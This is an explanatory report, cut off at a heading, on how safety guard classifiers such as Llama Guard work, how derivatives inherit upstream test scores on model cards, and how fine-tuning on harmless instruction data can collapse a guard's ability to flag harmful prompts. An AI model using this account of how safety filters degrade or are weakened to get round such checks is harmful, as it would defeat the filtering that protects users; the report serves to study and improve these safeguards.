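# Whether a guard model's safety claims can rest on upstream test results

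## What guard models are and how one is built from another

A guard model is a classifier that labels the messages going into or coming out of another AI model as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guard models as filters. When the guard flags a user's request or the chatbot's reply, the software can block the message or replace it with a refusal. Most current guards are language models, like the chatbots they filter, but retrained for this single task. Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Alibaba all publish guards with downloadable weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

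Downloadable weights make it easy to build one guard from another. A developer can host a copy, compress it, train it further or write new software around it, each of which takes far less work than building a guard from scratch. Not every developer tests the result. Publishers describe a model's uses, limits and test results in a document called a model card, and the card for a guard built this way may include results that someone else measured on the original. Whether those results can support a safety claim about the new guard depends on what changed between the two, and judging that requires some knowledge of how a guard works.

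### From conversation to verdict

Llama Guard, a series that Meta began in December 2023, is a useful example because many other guards descend from it or resemble it. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took Llama 2-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on new data. The data came from 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's own testers had labelled. Three quarters were used for training and the rest for evaluation.

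Each call sends the guard one text with four parts: an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of hazard categories, the conversation, and the required format of the answer. The guard generates its answer as text, like any language model. The first line is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. In the example that accompanies Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* (2025), a question about making a bomb produces "unsafe" and the code S9, for indiscriminate weapons. Llama Guard 4 has 14 such categories. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry body that develops shared AI benchmarks, and Meta added one for the abuse of code interpreters.

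Checking a request and checking a reply are different tasks. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the developer must leave out the reply when checking the request, but must include both when checking the reply, because the request supplies context. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under criminal planning.

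A guard's policy is the written list of categories it is given, or trained, to flag. Meta trained Llama Guard on one such list, and the developer supplies a list with every call. To train the model to follow the supplied list, Inan and colleagues took some harmful training examples, deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". The guard should therefore ignore a harm that the list omits, so a developer who shortens the list changes which answers are correct.

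*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier never receives the policy and instead learns an approximation of the labellers' rules from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models accept any policy the developer writes, along with the content to be checked. Some guards check material other than chat. AgentDoG, for example, examines the record of an AI agent's tool use over many steps. *UniGuard* (2026) introduces a small guard of that name and compares it with AgentDoG, general-purpose guards, and two guards trained to detect policy violations (PolicyGuard and DynaGuard). Where these models used different labels, the researchers mapped them all onto safe and unsafe to compare scores.

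A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* card describes how to use the probability at the first token as a score for "unsafe". The developer then picks a threshold, and the software flags content that scores above it. A message with a score of 0.3 passes at a threshold of 0.5 but gets flagged at 0.2, with no change to the model. Software that looks only at the generated word ignores the score and in effect uses a threshold of about 0.5, because the model normally generates the more likely word.

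A guard can check requests before they reach the chatbot (input filtering), replies before they reach the user (output filtering), or both. Input filtering stops harmful content early. Output filtering lets the chatbot try to answer a dubious request harmlessly, and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the refusal rate more. Meta warns that others may see different results.

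### Counting a guard's errors

A guard can miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and a single percentage can hide either failure. Suppose a guard checks 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 99 | 801 | 900 |
| All prompts | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

Four measures summarize this table:

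- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the guard flags: 69 of 100, or 69%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the guard flags: 99 of 900, or 11%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 69 of 168, or 41%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.51.

More than half of what this guard blocks is harmless, even with a false positive rate of 11%, because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones nine to one. If the same guard received 500 prompts of each kind, with recall and false positive rate unchanged, it would flag 345 harmful prompts and 55 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 86% and F1 to 0.77, although the guard would be no better than before. Test sets often look more like this even mix than ordinary traffic does. In the data that Inan and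 colleagues collected, for example, 48% of the prompts were unsafe. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the mix of harmful and harmless items behind it.

The 69% and 11% in the table are the rates Meta reports for Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on English text, measured on an in-house test set. Meta's F1 on the same test is 61%, higher than the 51% computed here, because its test set has a different mix of items and Meta averages over 13 hazard categories with equal weight.

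Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but usually flags more harmless ones too. Google, in its teaching material on classification, advises choosing a threshold according to how serious each kind of error is. For biology and self-harm, for example, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, then has a slower reasoning model review the content they flag. False positives are tolerable in the first stage because a second stage follows, but they would be far more annoying in a filter that blocks messages outright.

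All four measures also depend on the policy used to label items as harmful. If a guard was built for a different policy, some of its answers will be counted as errors where the two policies differ. Meta left competing models out of its Llama Guard 4 results for this reason. The original Llama Guard scored much higher on its own test set than on ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts with different labelling rules. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.945 for prompts from its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat.

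### What changes in a derivative

Anything made from an existing model is a derivative, and the existing model is its upstream model. Derivatives vary widely in how much they change the upstream model.

The smallest change is a hosted copy, where another company runs the same weights on its own machines. NVIDIA offers Llama Guard 4 this way. Its *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model, and reproduces Meta's test results alongside that notice. The difference from Meta's example code is the serving software, which loads the weights and runs the model for users. Meta's example uses the transformers library, while NVIDIA names vLLM, which is designed to serve many requests quickly.

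A quantized version stores the model's numerical weights at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits each instead of 16. This saves memory and often time, but may shift every weight slightly. Meta publishes an 8-bit Llama Guard 3 whose files are about 40% smaller, and Red Hat AI has made an 8-bit version of Llama Guard 4. Both companies tested the smaller model alongside the original. Hugging Face runs the largest site for sharing models, and its *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends documenting differences in performance between quantized and original versions.

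A wrapper is software around a model that builds the input, calls the model and turns its output into a verdict. It does not change the model's weights. The company Mozilla.ai maintains a wrapper for Llama Guard 3. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation, it accepts one user prompt and, optionally, one reply. It places them in a template that lists the 14 categories, runs the model, and marks the content as invalid if the generated text contains the word "unsafe" in upper or lower case. It returns no score, so developers have no threshold to adjust.

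Another developer could make different choices at each of those steps. Their wrapper might pass in ten turns of conversation, drop half the categories, or flag content at a score of 0.2, and its users would get different verdicts from the same weights. Mozilla.ai measured its own wrapper's false positive rate at 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench. Both benchmarks test whether a system rejects harmless prompts that sound dangerous, yet the rates differ more than fourfold, so quoting only one can mislead.

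Fine-tuning changes a model's weights or adds new ones. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on guards for specialized fields, cites the example of Aegis-Guard, a version of Llama Guard fine-tuned on a different safety dataset. Aegis-Guard's developers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones, to produce two guards named Defensive and Permissive. Much of the appeal of starting from an existing guard is that it takes less labelled data. When Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, it performed about as well as plain Llama 2-7B fine-tuned on all of it.

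Without that training, Llama 2-7B produced only malformed output when given the guard's instructions. Yet nearly every guard begins as a general model like this. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists NVIDIA's NemotronGuard as a descendant of Llama 3.1, and Alibaba's Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard as descendants of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

Llama Guard 4 went through a more drastic conversion. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) describes its upstream model, Llama 4 Scout, as a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters. Some layers of such a model contain several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. In Scout, each of these layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and a small router that chooses among sixteen routed experts. Meta deleted all the routed experts and the routers, kept the shared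 experts, and did no further general training. This left a dense model with 12 billion parameters, about a ninth of Scout's size. Meta then trained it to classify, mostly on data from two Llama Guard 3 models, with added multilingual examples and examples containing several images.

Llama Guard 4 takes its weights from Llama 4 Scout and much of its training data from another earlier model. Meta tested the new guard as a classifier. Scout's scores on coding or image questions could not have replaced those tests, because they measure a different task.

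These changes can also accumulate. A developer might wrap an 8-bit copy of a fine-tuned guard and run it on unfamiliar serving software. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a field for recording a model's relation to its base model, with four values: adapter (a small set of added weights, as in LoRA), merge, quantized and finetune. None of these covers a hosted copy or a wrapper, so anyone who publishes one has to explain the relation in the text of the card.

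### A wrapper without tests

Suppose a company with a homework-help chatbot downloads Llama Guard 4 and leaves the weights unchanged. Its developers write a wrapper that inserts each conversation into a template, with their own wording of the category list, and blocks a message whenever the output contains "unsafe". They run no tests. Then a school asks how safe the filter is, and the developers have to put something on the model card. Their only figures are the 69% recall and 11% false positive rate that Meta measured with its own setup and test set.

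The strictest view is that only the company's own evaluation counts, so the company has no performance figure to report until it runs one. The most permissive view is that the company can rely on Meta's result because it uses the same weights Meta tested. A middle view is that the company can rely on an upstream result under certain conditions, which it would have to state and show that it meets.

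OpenAI has made this kind of conditional argument about its own guard models, which it fine-tuned from its general gpt-oss models. It had earlier estimated the worst-case scenarios from releasing the gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* concludes that those estimates also apply to the guards, because the fine-tuning added no biological or cybersecurity data. That argument concerns what someone could misuse the models for, while the school is asking how often the filter makes mistakes.

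## How upstream results end up on downstream model cards

The developers of the homework filter can start from the upstream model's card. On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file in the same repository as the weights, so anyone who duplicates the repository also copies the card, including the original test results. Those results stay as they are unless someone deliberately removes or relabels them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a study of how to reorganize long cards, excluded derivative models because their cards "often extend the base model's card" and the researchers wanted original text. This removed 55 of the 231 cards they had selected by then.

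Developers extend an upstream model card in several ways, some of which make it much harder for a reader to tell who tested what.

### Copied cards, pointers and borrowed scores

Copying the whole card takes the least work. Suppose a hobbyist compresses Llama Guard 4 and uploads the result with Meta's card unedited. Meta wrote that card in the first person, so a page under the hobbyist's name now describes what "we" found in internal tests. The findings are correct for the model Meta tested, but visitors will download the compressed version with no warning on the card that it is a different model.

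Other developers write a short card and refer readers to the upstream card for the rest. *Model Card for LlamaGuard-7b-GGUF* accompanies two compressed copies of the original Llama Guard in GGUF, a file format for running language models on local machines. According to the card, the 5-bit version "preserves most of the model's performance" and the 4-bit version saves more memory. The card links to Meta's for details, without presenting Meta's tests as the uploader's own. But it gives no figure to support "most", and Meta's card cannot supply one because Meta's results describe the model before this compression.

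A Hugging Face user called tengsnake gives more technical detail on the card for a 4-bit copy of Llama Guard 4. The card names Meta's model as the base and lists the layers that tengsnake compressed. According to the card, the output layer stayed at 16 bits because vLLM would otherwise have had trouble loading the file. An engineer could use this information to make a similar copy, but the card includes no safety results. Its sample code gives the guard questions meant for a chatbot, asking it to name the animal on a piece of candy and the capital of France.

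An untested compressed file can fail almost completely. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran 305 files of code-writing models from the official library of Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although less compressed versions of the same models worked. The broken files produced text at normal speed without crashing, so a user would have had to read the answers to notice. None of the registries Patodiya examined documented a functional test of its files. All seven broken files were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters, which is some reassurance about a 7-billion-parameter guard at 4 or 5 bits. That reassurance is limited because Patodiya tested programming rather than classification, and a guard can work as software while giving different verdicts from the original.

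Some developers display upstream scores and name their source. Mozilla.ai does this in any-guardrail, the software that contains its Llama Guard wrapper. *Introducing any-guardrail* presents the software as a common interface for testing safety models. The example record in Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* gives an F1 score of 0.91 for the company deepset's detector of prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in a text to hijack the model that reads it. The record labels the score "published", links to deepset's own page, and flags contamination because deepset trained the detector on the same dataset. Readers can therefore see that Mozilla.ai did not measure the score and that the detector may do worse on unfamiliar text.

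The homework-help company would mislead the school if it printed Meta's 69% recall under the name of its own filter without explanation. The number is real, but the school would think it came from a test of the company's product. This can happen by accident, for example if someone shortening the card for a brochure deletes the one line that credits Meta.

A reader who suspects that a score is inherited has to identify the upstream model before they can check. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tests how often a card's text names that model. It uses 2,055 cases in which a derivative's base model was known, nearly all of them fine-tunes, and extracts every model name from the derivative's card. The correct base model was among those names in 54.3% of cases, and it was almost always the first one mentioned. The share would probably be higher for complete cards, because a card's metadata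 block may also name the base model, and the dataset had that block removed.

### NVIDIA's card for Llama Guard 4

NVIDIA's card for its hosted copy of Llama Guard 4 falls between crediting the upstream results and presenting them as NVIDIA's own. Near the top, NVIDIA states that the model is not its own and links to Meta's original card, but further down it becomes unclear whose results the card is reporting.

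After the introduction, the card has what looks like a standard NVIDIA form, with entries for licence, architecture, inputs, outputs, supported hardware and datasets. Under "Evaluation Dataset", NVIDIA lists the "Benchmark Score" as "Undisclosed" and gives the same answer for how the test data was collected and labelled. Yet a few paragraphs later, a section on classifier performance gives twelve scores, covering recall, false positive rate and F1 for English text, multilingual text, single images and multiple images.

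Meta probably wrote the card's passages on pruning, training, evaluation and limitations, and NVIDIA filled in the rest of the form. No headings or quotation marks separate the two companies' text, and both use the first person. In the part about hardware, "Our AI models" run best on NVIDIA's chips, so "our" means NVIDIA. A little later, the "we" in "we develop a method to prune" Llama 4 Scout can only mean Meta. The card then gives findings from "some internal tests" and a table of results based on an "in-house test set". A reader who knows how Llama Guard 4 was developed can work out that the test set is Meta's, but someone who goes straight to the table on an NVIDIA page has good reason to think it is NVIDIA's.

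The end of the card makes the scores easier to misread. NVIDIA's form resumes there, listing vLLM as the engine and "NVIDIA Lovelace", a generation of its chips, as the "Test Hardware". NVIDIA does not explain which test this refers to, and the card does not establish what software Meta used for its evaluation. A reader could easily combine the two entries with the table above and wrongly conclude that the scores come from vLLM running on Lovelace chips, that is, from the service on offer.

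"Undisclosed" is no clearer. NVIDIA may have run no benchmark, run one and kept the score private, or put a default answer in a field that did not suit somebody else's model. A customer would draw a different conclusion from each about how well anyone understands the hosted version.

NVIDIA isn't concealing the source, since the notice near the top links to Meta's own page, where the same table appears and "we" can only mean Meta. A heading that credited Meta with the evaluation would remove most of the ambiguity. The ambiguity matters because developers may rely on the card when they do their own checks. In the closing section, NVIDIA asks them to work with their own teams to make sure the model meets the requirements of their industry and use case. If the homework-help company used NVIDIA's service, it would start that work with only Meta's scores, but might well believe that NVIDIA had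 measured them too.

### How much evidence cards usually contain

Many model cards have no test results to be ambiguous about. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of about two million models on Hugging Face, found a card for 67% of them. The median card had 238 words, which leaves little room to describe test conditions.

Guards are text classifiers, and the most useful comparison is a study of sentiment classifiers. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators each checked every model card against the 39 entries in Hugging Face's card template, marked each entry as fully, partly or not filled in, and decided by majority. Around 74% of the cards contained no information about evaluation, and 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations.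 For 23% of the models, the annotators could not tell which output label meant positive and which meant negative. The entry that would identify an upstream model, "Finetuned from model", is optional in the template.

Kadasi and colleagues then ran the models and compared the results with the scores on the cards. About 60% of the models had no reported score. Of those they could compare, about 88% scored lower than the figures on their cards, and the researchers conclude in the abstract that developers "overstate their models' performance". That conclusion is too strong, because almost none of the cards specified the evaluation data and the researchers substituted public datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news. A model can do worse on tweets than on its developer's data even if the developer didn't exaggerate.

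The comparison is better evidence that scores do not carry over well from one kind of text to another. In a further test on 1,000 Reddit comments, the models averaged an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.74 on their cards. The test itself may explain some of the drop, because the students who labelled the comments often disagreed (their agreement was 0.46, where 1 is perfect). But the gap is large, and the models tested were the same ones the cards described. Anyone who relies on an inherited result faces a change of model as well as a change of test data.

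Popular general models have fuller documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models with public weights as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content. The study identified this content largely by keyword search, so its figures measure how many developers mention a risk, not how many tested for it. Safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without a test procedure or an observed failure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) similarly found that about 65% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 52 different section names for evaluation, which makes it hard to search for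 missing results automatically.

A long card may also be uninformative. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models have in common, measured documentation by features such as length, links and code samples. After reading 20 of the cards, the researchers noted that these features cannot distinguish a long generic card from one that explains a model's limitations. A card copied from upstream would score as well as the original.

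Chae and colleagues are unusual in discussing derivatives directly. They use the term "hidden heritage" for when a model's safety behaviour comes from an upstream system and the developer does not disclose the connection. Someone who builds on such a model cannot tell where its tendency to refuse certain requests came from, or whether it inherited problems from the upstream data. The researchers also worry that safety information gets lost as people modify and republish models. Inherited scores are the reverse problem, but both can occur together, for instance if a developer keeps the upstream results table and drops the upstream warnings. Their proposed card template therefore puts a model's ancestry ahead of its benchmark scores. They also suggest that developers sign cards cryptographically and that hosting platforms pass ancestry information on automatically. A signature would prove who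 wrote a card, but not that the card describes the weights published with it.

When developers do publish scores, they seldom give enough detail for others to repeat the test. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a public tool that gathers reported results and checks what information comes with them. At the time of the paper, it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For most benchmarks, the tool checks for the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the maximum output length. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

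For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the collection had results from both the model's developer (first-party) and someone else (third-party). On average, the first-party results included 0.0% of the basic reproducibility settings, and the third-party results included 16.6%. The zero is striking because developers presumably know their own settings best. It may partly reflect how the data was collected, since the database could easily lack a setting that a developer mentions only in the appendix of a long report. A reader who consults the public record would still not see that setting.

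Recording these two settings is also a minimal requirement for a guard, since a developer could record both and still leave out the threshold and the list of hazard categories.

Independent checks are rare too. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. However, results from the developer alone were much rarer on safety benchmarks (0.8%) than on benchmarks for AI agents (15.1%).

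The collection had grown to 134,652 combinations by November 2026, according to the tool's home page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, and 78% of them lacked at least one item about the test set-up. The fall from 96.5% may not mean that developers are disclosing more, because the mix of sources also changed, with outsiders now accounting for 92% of the entries.

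### Recording who measured what

Part of the problem is the model card itself. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from Evaluation Cards, points out that the original 2019 proposal for model cards predates today's general-purpose models. That proposal does not require developers to state the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each score. *EvalCards* proposes a compact form with those entries and a section for outside risk assessments, which names the evaluator and links to the assessment of the tested version. When the team filled in the form for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base using public information, every safety entry was "N.A."

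To recognize an inherited result, a reader needs to know who ran the evaluation and which version of the model they tested. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), the shared database from which Evaluation Cards draws its results, has fields for both in its standard record of a single evaluation run. One field shows whether somebody ran the test themselves or collected the result from a paper or leaderboard. Another shows whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor of the record. Other fields cover the exact model, the hosting service or serving software, the generation settings and the meaning of the metric. Contributors can also attach the individual prompts and answers.

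The format would settle most of the open questions about NVIDIA's card. Meta's table would become a set of records that name Meta's model, list Meta as the first-party evaluator, and note that the numbers come from documentation. If NVIDIA repeated the test on its own service, the result would be a separate record with a different evaluator and platform. The database would keep both results even if they disagreed. Batzner and colleagues show why this is useful with an older model, LLaMA 65B. Different sources reported its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the harness, the software that feeds test questions to a model and marks the answers.

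The format still depends on contributors to fill it in. Few fields are required, because the designers would rather have an incomplete record than none. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, model providers had identified the platform that served their model only 2% of the time. Without that entry, a reader cannot tell a test of Meta's original set-up from a test of a hosted copy.

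Mozilla.ai built a stricter system specifically for guards. Its documentation offers users "measured or recycled benchmark numbers", and each score in the any-guardrail registry is tagged to show which kind it is. Mozilla.ai tags a score "published" if it took the number from somebody else's page, and includes a link. It tags a score "measured" if its own harness produced the number, and includes the harness version.

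The registry also restricts which scores users see side by side. Two scores are comparable only if they share a dataset, dataset revision, label mapping (which of the dataset's labels count as harmful), metric, threshold rule and harness. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* gives the example of ToxicChat, which has two revisions whose scores should not appear in the same ranking. The same applies to F1 scores measured at a threshold of 0.5 and those measured at each guard's best threshold. Because the harness has to match, a score from an upstream developer's card can never appear in the same ranking as one that Mozilla.ai measured. A missing score appears as a dash so that users don't mistake it for a zero.

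Such a system depends on complete entries, and Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation is incomplete. It lists six results, all tagged as measured, with the harness version and the threshold rule, but the dataset revision is "unspecified" for all six. If the software compares that field literally, it would treat two scores from different revisions as matching because both are marked "unspecified". The safeguard would then fail in the case Mozilla.ai uses to explain it.

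The page also doesn't identify which model produced the results. Mozilla.ai's wrapper supports two versions of Llama Guard 3, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, but the page has a single results table for both. The scores may well belong to the smaller version, because the page gives the default model's licence as Llama 3.2, which is the smaller version's licence. Someone who deploys the larger version might then be relying on results inherited from the smaller one, even though a single developer, Mozilla.ai, ran the tests and labelled them as its own.

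### What Hugging Face's badges establish

Most people who download a guard will look at its Hugging Face page rather than a specialist database. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes the model card as an overview "from the author's perspective", and until recently nothing on the page distinguished the author's scores from anyone else's. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (February 4, 2026) announced that scores now go into small structured files in the model's repository, which the site displays on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. Anyone can propose a score for any model by submitting such a file as a pull request, a suggested change that the repository's owner can accept or close.

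A score can carry one or more badges. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* sets out the conditions:

| Badge | Condition | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A valid token shows that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service with the Inspect AI software | Whether the test suits the intended use, and whether the model had seen the test items in training |
| Source | The entry links to evaluation logs or another outside source | Whether the linked page supports the score |
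| Community | Somebody submitted the score through a pull request that is still open | Whether anyone has checked it |
| Leaderboard | The entry links to the benchmark's dataset | Who ran the test |

The February post describes the "verified" badge as proof "that the results can be reproduced", which goes further than the documentation. The condition in the documentation supports the narrower claim that the run took place on Hugging Face's own machines with known software, so nobody typed in an invented number. Others can also repeat the run, because the benchmark's specification is public. This is a real improvement on an unexplained figure in a model card. But Hugging Face acknowledges that the system will not stop developers from training on test sets or close the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance.

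If Meta obtained a verified score for Llama Guard 4, the badge would cover the weights and prompts used in that run, but not the homework-help company's wrapper or a 4-bit copy on a laptop.

The badge system could even make an inherited result look more official. Each results file must name the benchmark, the task and the value, and everything else is optional. There is no field for the model that was tested, because the site infers it from the repository containing the file. If a developer duplicates a repository, compresses the weights and leaves the results folder in place, the site will attribute the upstream scores to the compressed model. The developer can prevent this by deleting the files, or by using the optional notes and source link to explain where the scores came from.

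Model owners can also close a pull request and hide a result on their own model's page, so the absence of a poor score there is weak evidence that nobody has measured one.

A link to the Every Eval Ever database restores some of the missing detail. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that turns the database's records into Hugging Face's files and adds a link back to the full record. Before submitting anything, the converter checks for existing scores for the same model and benchmark and flags any that conflict. A person then has to approve the submission. The link appears as a "source" badge, and readers who click it can find the evaluator, the tested model and, where the contributor recorded them, the settings.

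The coalition also has a verified mark, which is easy to confuse with Hugging Face's. A checkmark on the coalition's site means that an organization submitted the data through its official Hugging Face account. It doesn't cover how the test was run. If NVIDIA submitted Meta's table through its official account, the checkmark would be accurate, but readers would still have to look up who ran the test.

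For now, guard models gain little from either system. The converter handles MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K, which test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. None measures how well a model separates safe messages from unsafe ones. Developers can register other datasets as benchmarks, but Hugging Face has to approve each one. Until somebody registers a suitable test for guards, the scores on a guard's page will mostly be those its developer typed into the card.

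## What fine-tuning does to a guard model

A score on a model card describes the tested weights, and fine-tuning changes how a guard behaves. The new guard may be better, worse, or better at one task and worse at another. Much depends on the new training data, and even data with no harmful content can make the guard worse.

### Why harmless data can do damage

At each small step of fine-tuning, the training software measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired answers in a batch of examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Those weights also help the guard tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the adjustment depends only on the batch. If the examples are all recipes and travel tips, the guard can lose its ability to recognize a question about bombs without the error rising, because no example tests that ability.

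As a guard reads a prompt, each of its layers converts the text into a long list of numbers called activations. In a working guard, harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations, and the verdict depends on that difference. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, measure the separation at a given layer with the Fisher score:

Fisher score = ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖ ÷ (σ(harmful) + σ(harmless) + ε)

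Here μ is the average activation of a group of prompts, so the top of the fraction is the distance between the two averages. σ is the average distance between the prompts in a group and that group's average, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score falls if the groups move closer together or if the prompts within each group scatter. For IBM's guard Granite Guardian, the averages were 12.19 apart before fine-tuning and the score was 0.68, so the two spreads added up to about 18. The groups can still be separate when the score is below 1, because activations have thousands of dimensions and prompts can differ widely in ways unrelated to harm.

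Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't optimize for this score, so the score survives only if the new task happens to require the same distinction or the training is too light to disturb it.

### Three guards trained on Alpaca

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guards: Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, and WildGuard, an open guard built on the general model Mistral-7B. They used 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions paired with helpful answers. They made three passes through the data, using a form of LoRA that keeps the original weights in 4 bits. With 32 examples per update, this came to fewer than 200 updates.

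They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords. An output counted as a refusal if the guard explicitly declined, as compliance if it supplied harmful content, and as ambiguous if it did neither.

| Guard | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian | Refusals | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| | Ambiguous outputs | 15% | 100% | 20% |
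| | Fisher score | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| WildGuard | Refusals | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| | Ambiguous outputs | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| | Fisher score | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| LlamaGuard | Refusals | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| | Ambiguous outputs | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| | Fisher score | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Granite Guardian stopped refusing, and the researchers describe its outputs as off-topic and incoherent. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one to three, but the separation between its harmful and harmless activations weakened, so the researchers class it as partly degraded. They suggest that guards are more fragile than chat models because guards represent harm mostly in a few directions of activation space, which training can easily overwrite.

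The last column shows the effect of a penalty they designed to prevent the damage. Before training, they ran 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts (some of them repeats) through the original guard. From the activations they extracted 32 directions, in a way that gave most weight to the difference between the two groups' averages. During training, they ran prompts from this set through the changing guard and measured how far its activations had moved along each direction. They squared these movements, counting directions with large activations more heavily, and added the sum to the ordinary training error:

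total loss = task loss + λ × safety penalty

The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Every 20 steps, the software compares the weight changes that would reduce the task loss with those that would reduce the penalty. It expresses their agreement as a number *s* between −1 (opposed) and 1 (aligned), then multiplies λ by 1 − *s*/2 to get a new target. λ therefore rises when learning the new task would weaken the old distinction. Smoothing limits each change in λ to 2.5%.

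With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, close to its original 17. WildGuard's refusals recovered to four, compared with seven originally. WildGuard did better in a larger test on four public sets of harmful requests, where Llama Guard 3 judged whether WildGuard's output was harmful. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the original model, 17.1% after plain fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty.

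### How much the experiment establishes

Each of the 20 prompts counts for five percentage points. Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none is far too large to be chance, but LlamaGuard's rise from one to three could easily be. Hossain and colleagues don't say whether the 20 test prompts were separate from those used in the penalty. If they overlapped, the recovery to 75% would partly reflect training on the test prompts.

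A bigger problem is that the experiment measures refusal, which is a chatbot behavior, while guards such as Llama Guard output labels. Before fine-tuning, the keyword search couldn't classify 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs or 65% of WildGuard's. If "unsafe" was not among the keywords, as those figures suggest, a guard that labeled all 20 prompts "unsafe" would have scored 0%. The researchers report neither recall nor a false positive rate for any of the three guards, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmful prompts each one would have flagged before or after fine-tuning.

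Granite Guardian's internal measurements are also odd. After fine-tuning, the distance between its harmful and harmless averages was 0.00, and so was the similarity between its new and old activations. Forgetting would normally leave some difference between a factual question and a request for a weapon. The formulas would give exactly these zeros if the final layer returned all zeros for every prompt, which can happen when training fails numerically. Hossain and colleagues don't discuss this possibility or report repeat runs, so the most dramatic result in the paper may be partly due to a single bad run.

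The fine-tuning data, Alpaca, contains no safe or unsafe labels. It trains a model to answer instructions, so a guard that starts answering prompts instead of classifying them is doing what it was trained to do. A developer could make the mistake of using such data, for instance by training every model in a product on the same company documents. But a developer who wants a better guard for medical or legal conversations would normally use labelled examples, and then the training error would rise if the guard stopped distinguishing harmful content from harmless content.

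The experiment shows that fine-tuning on innocent data can break a guard's output, and the failure is easy to miss. If a guard produced off-topic text, Mozilla.ai's wrapper would find no "unsafe" in it and let nearly every message through without an error, while the model card would still list the upstream recall. The Alpaca experiment doesn't show how much performance a guard usually loses when it is carefully tuned for a new domain.

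### Training on moderation data

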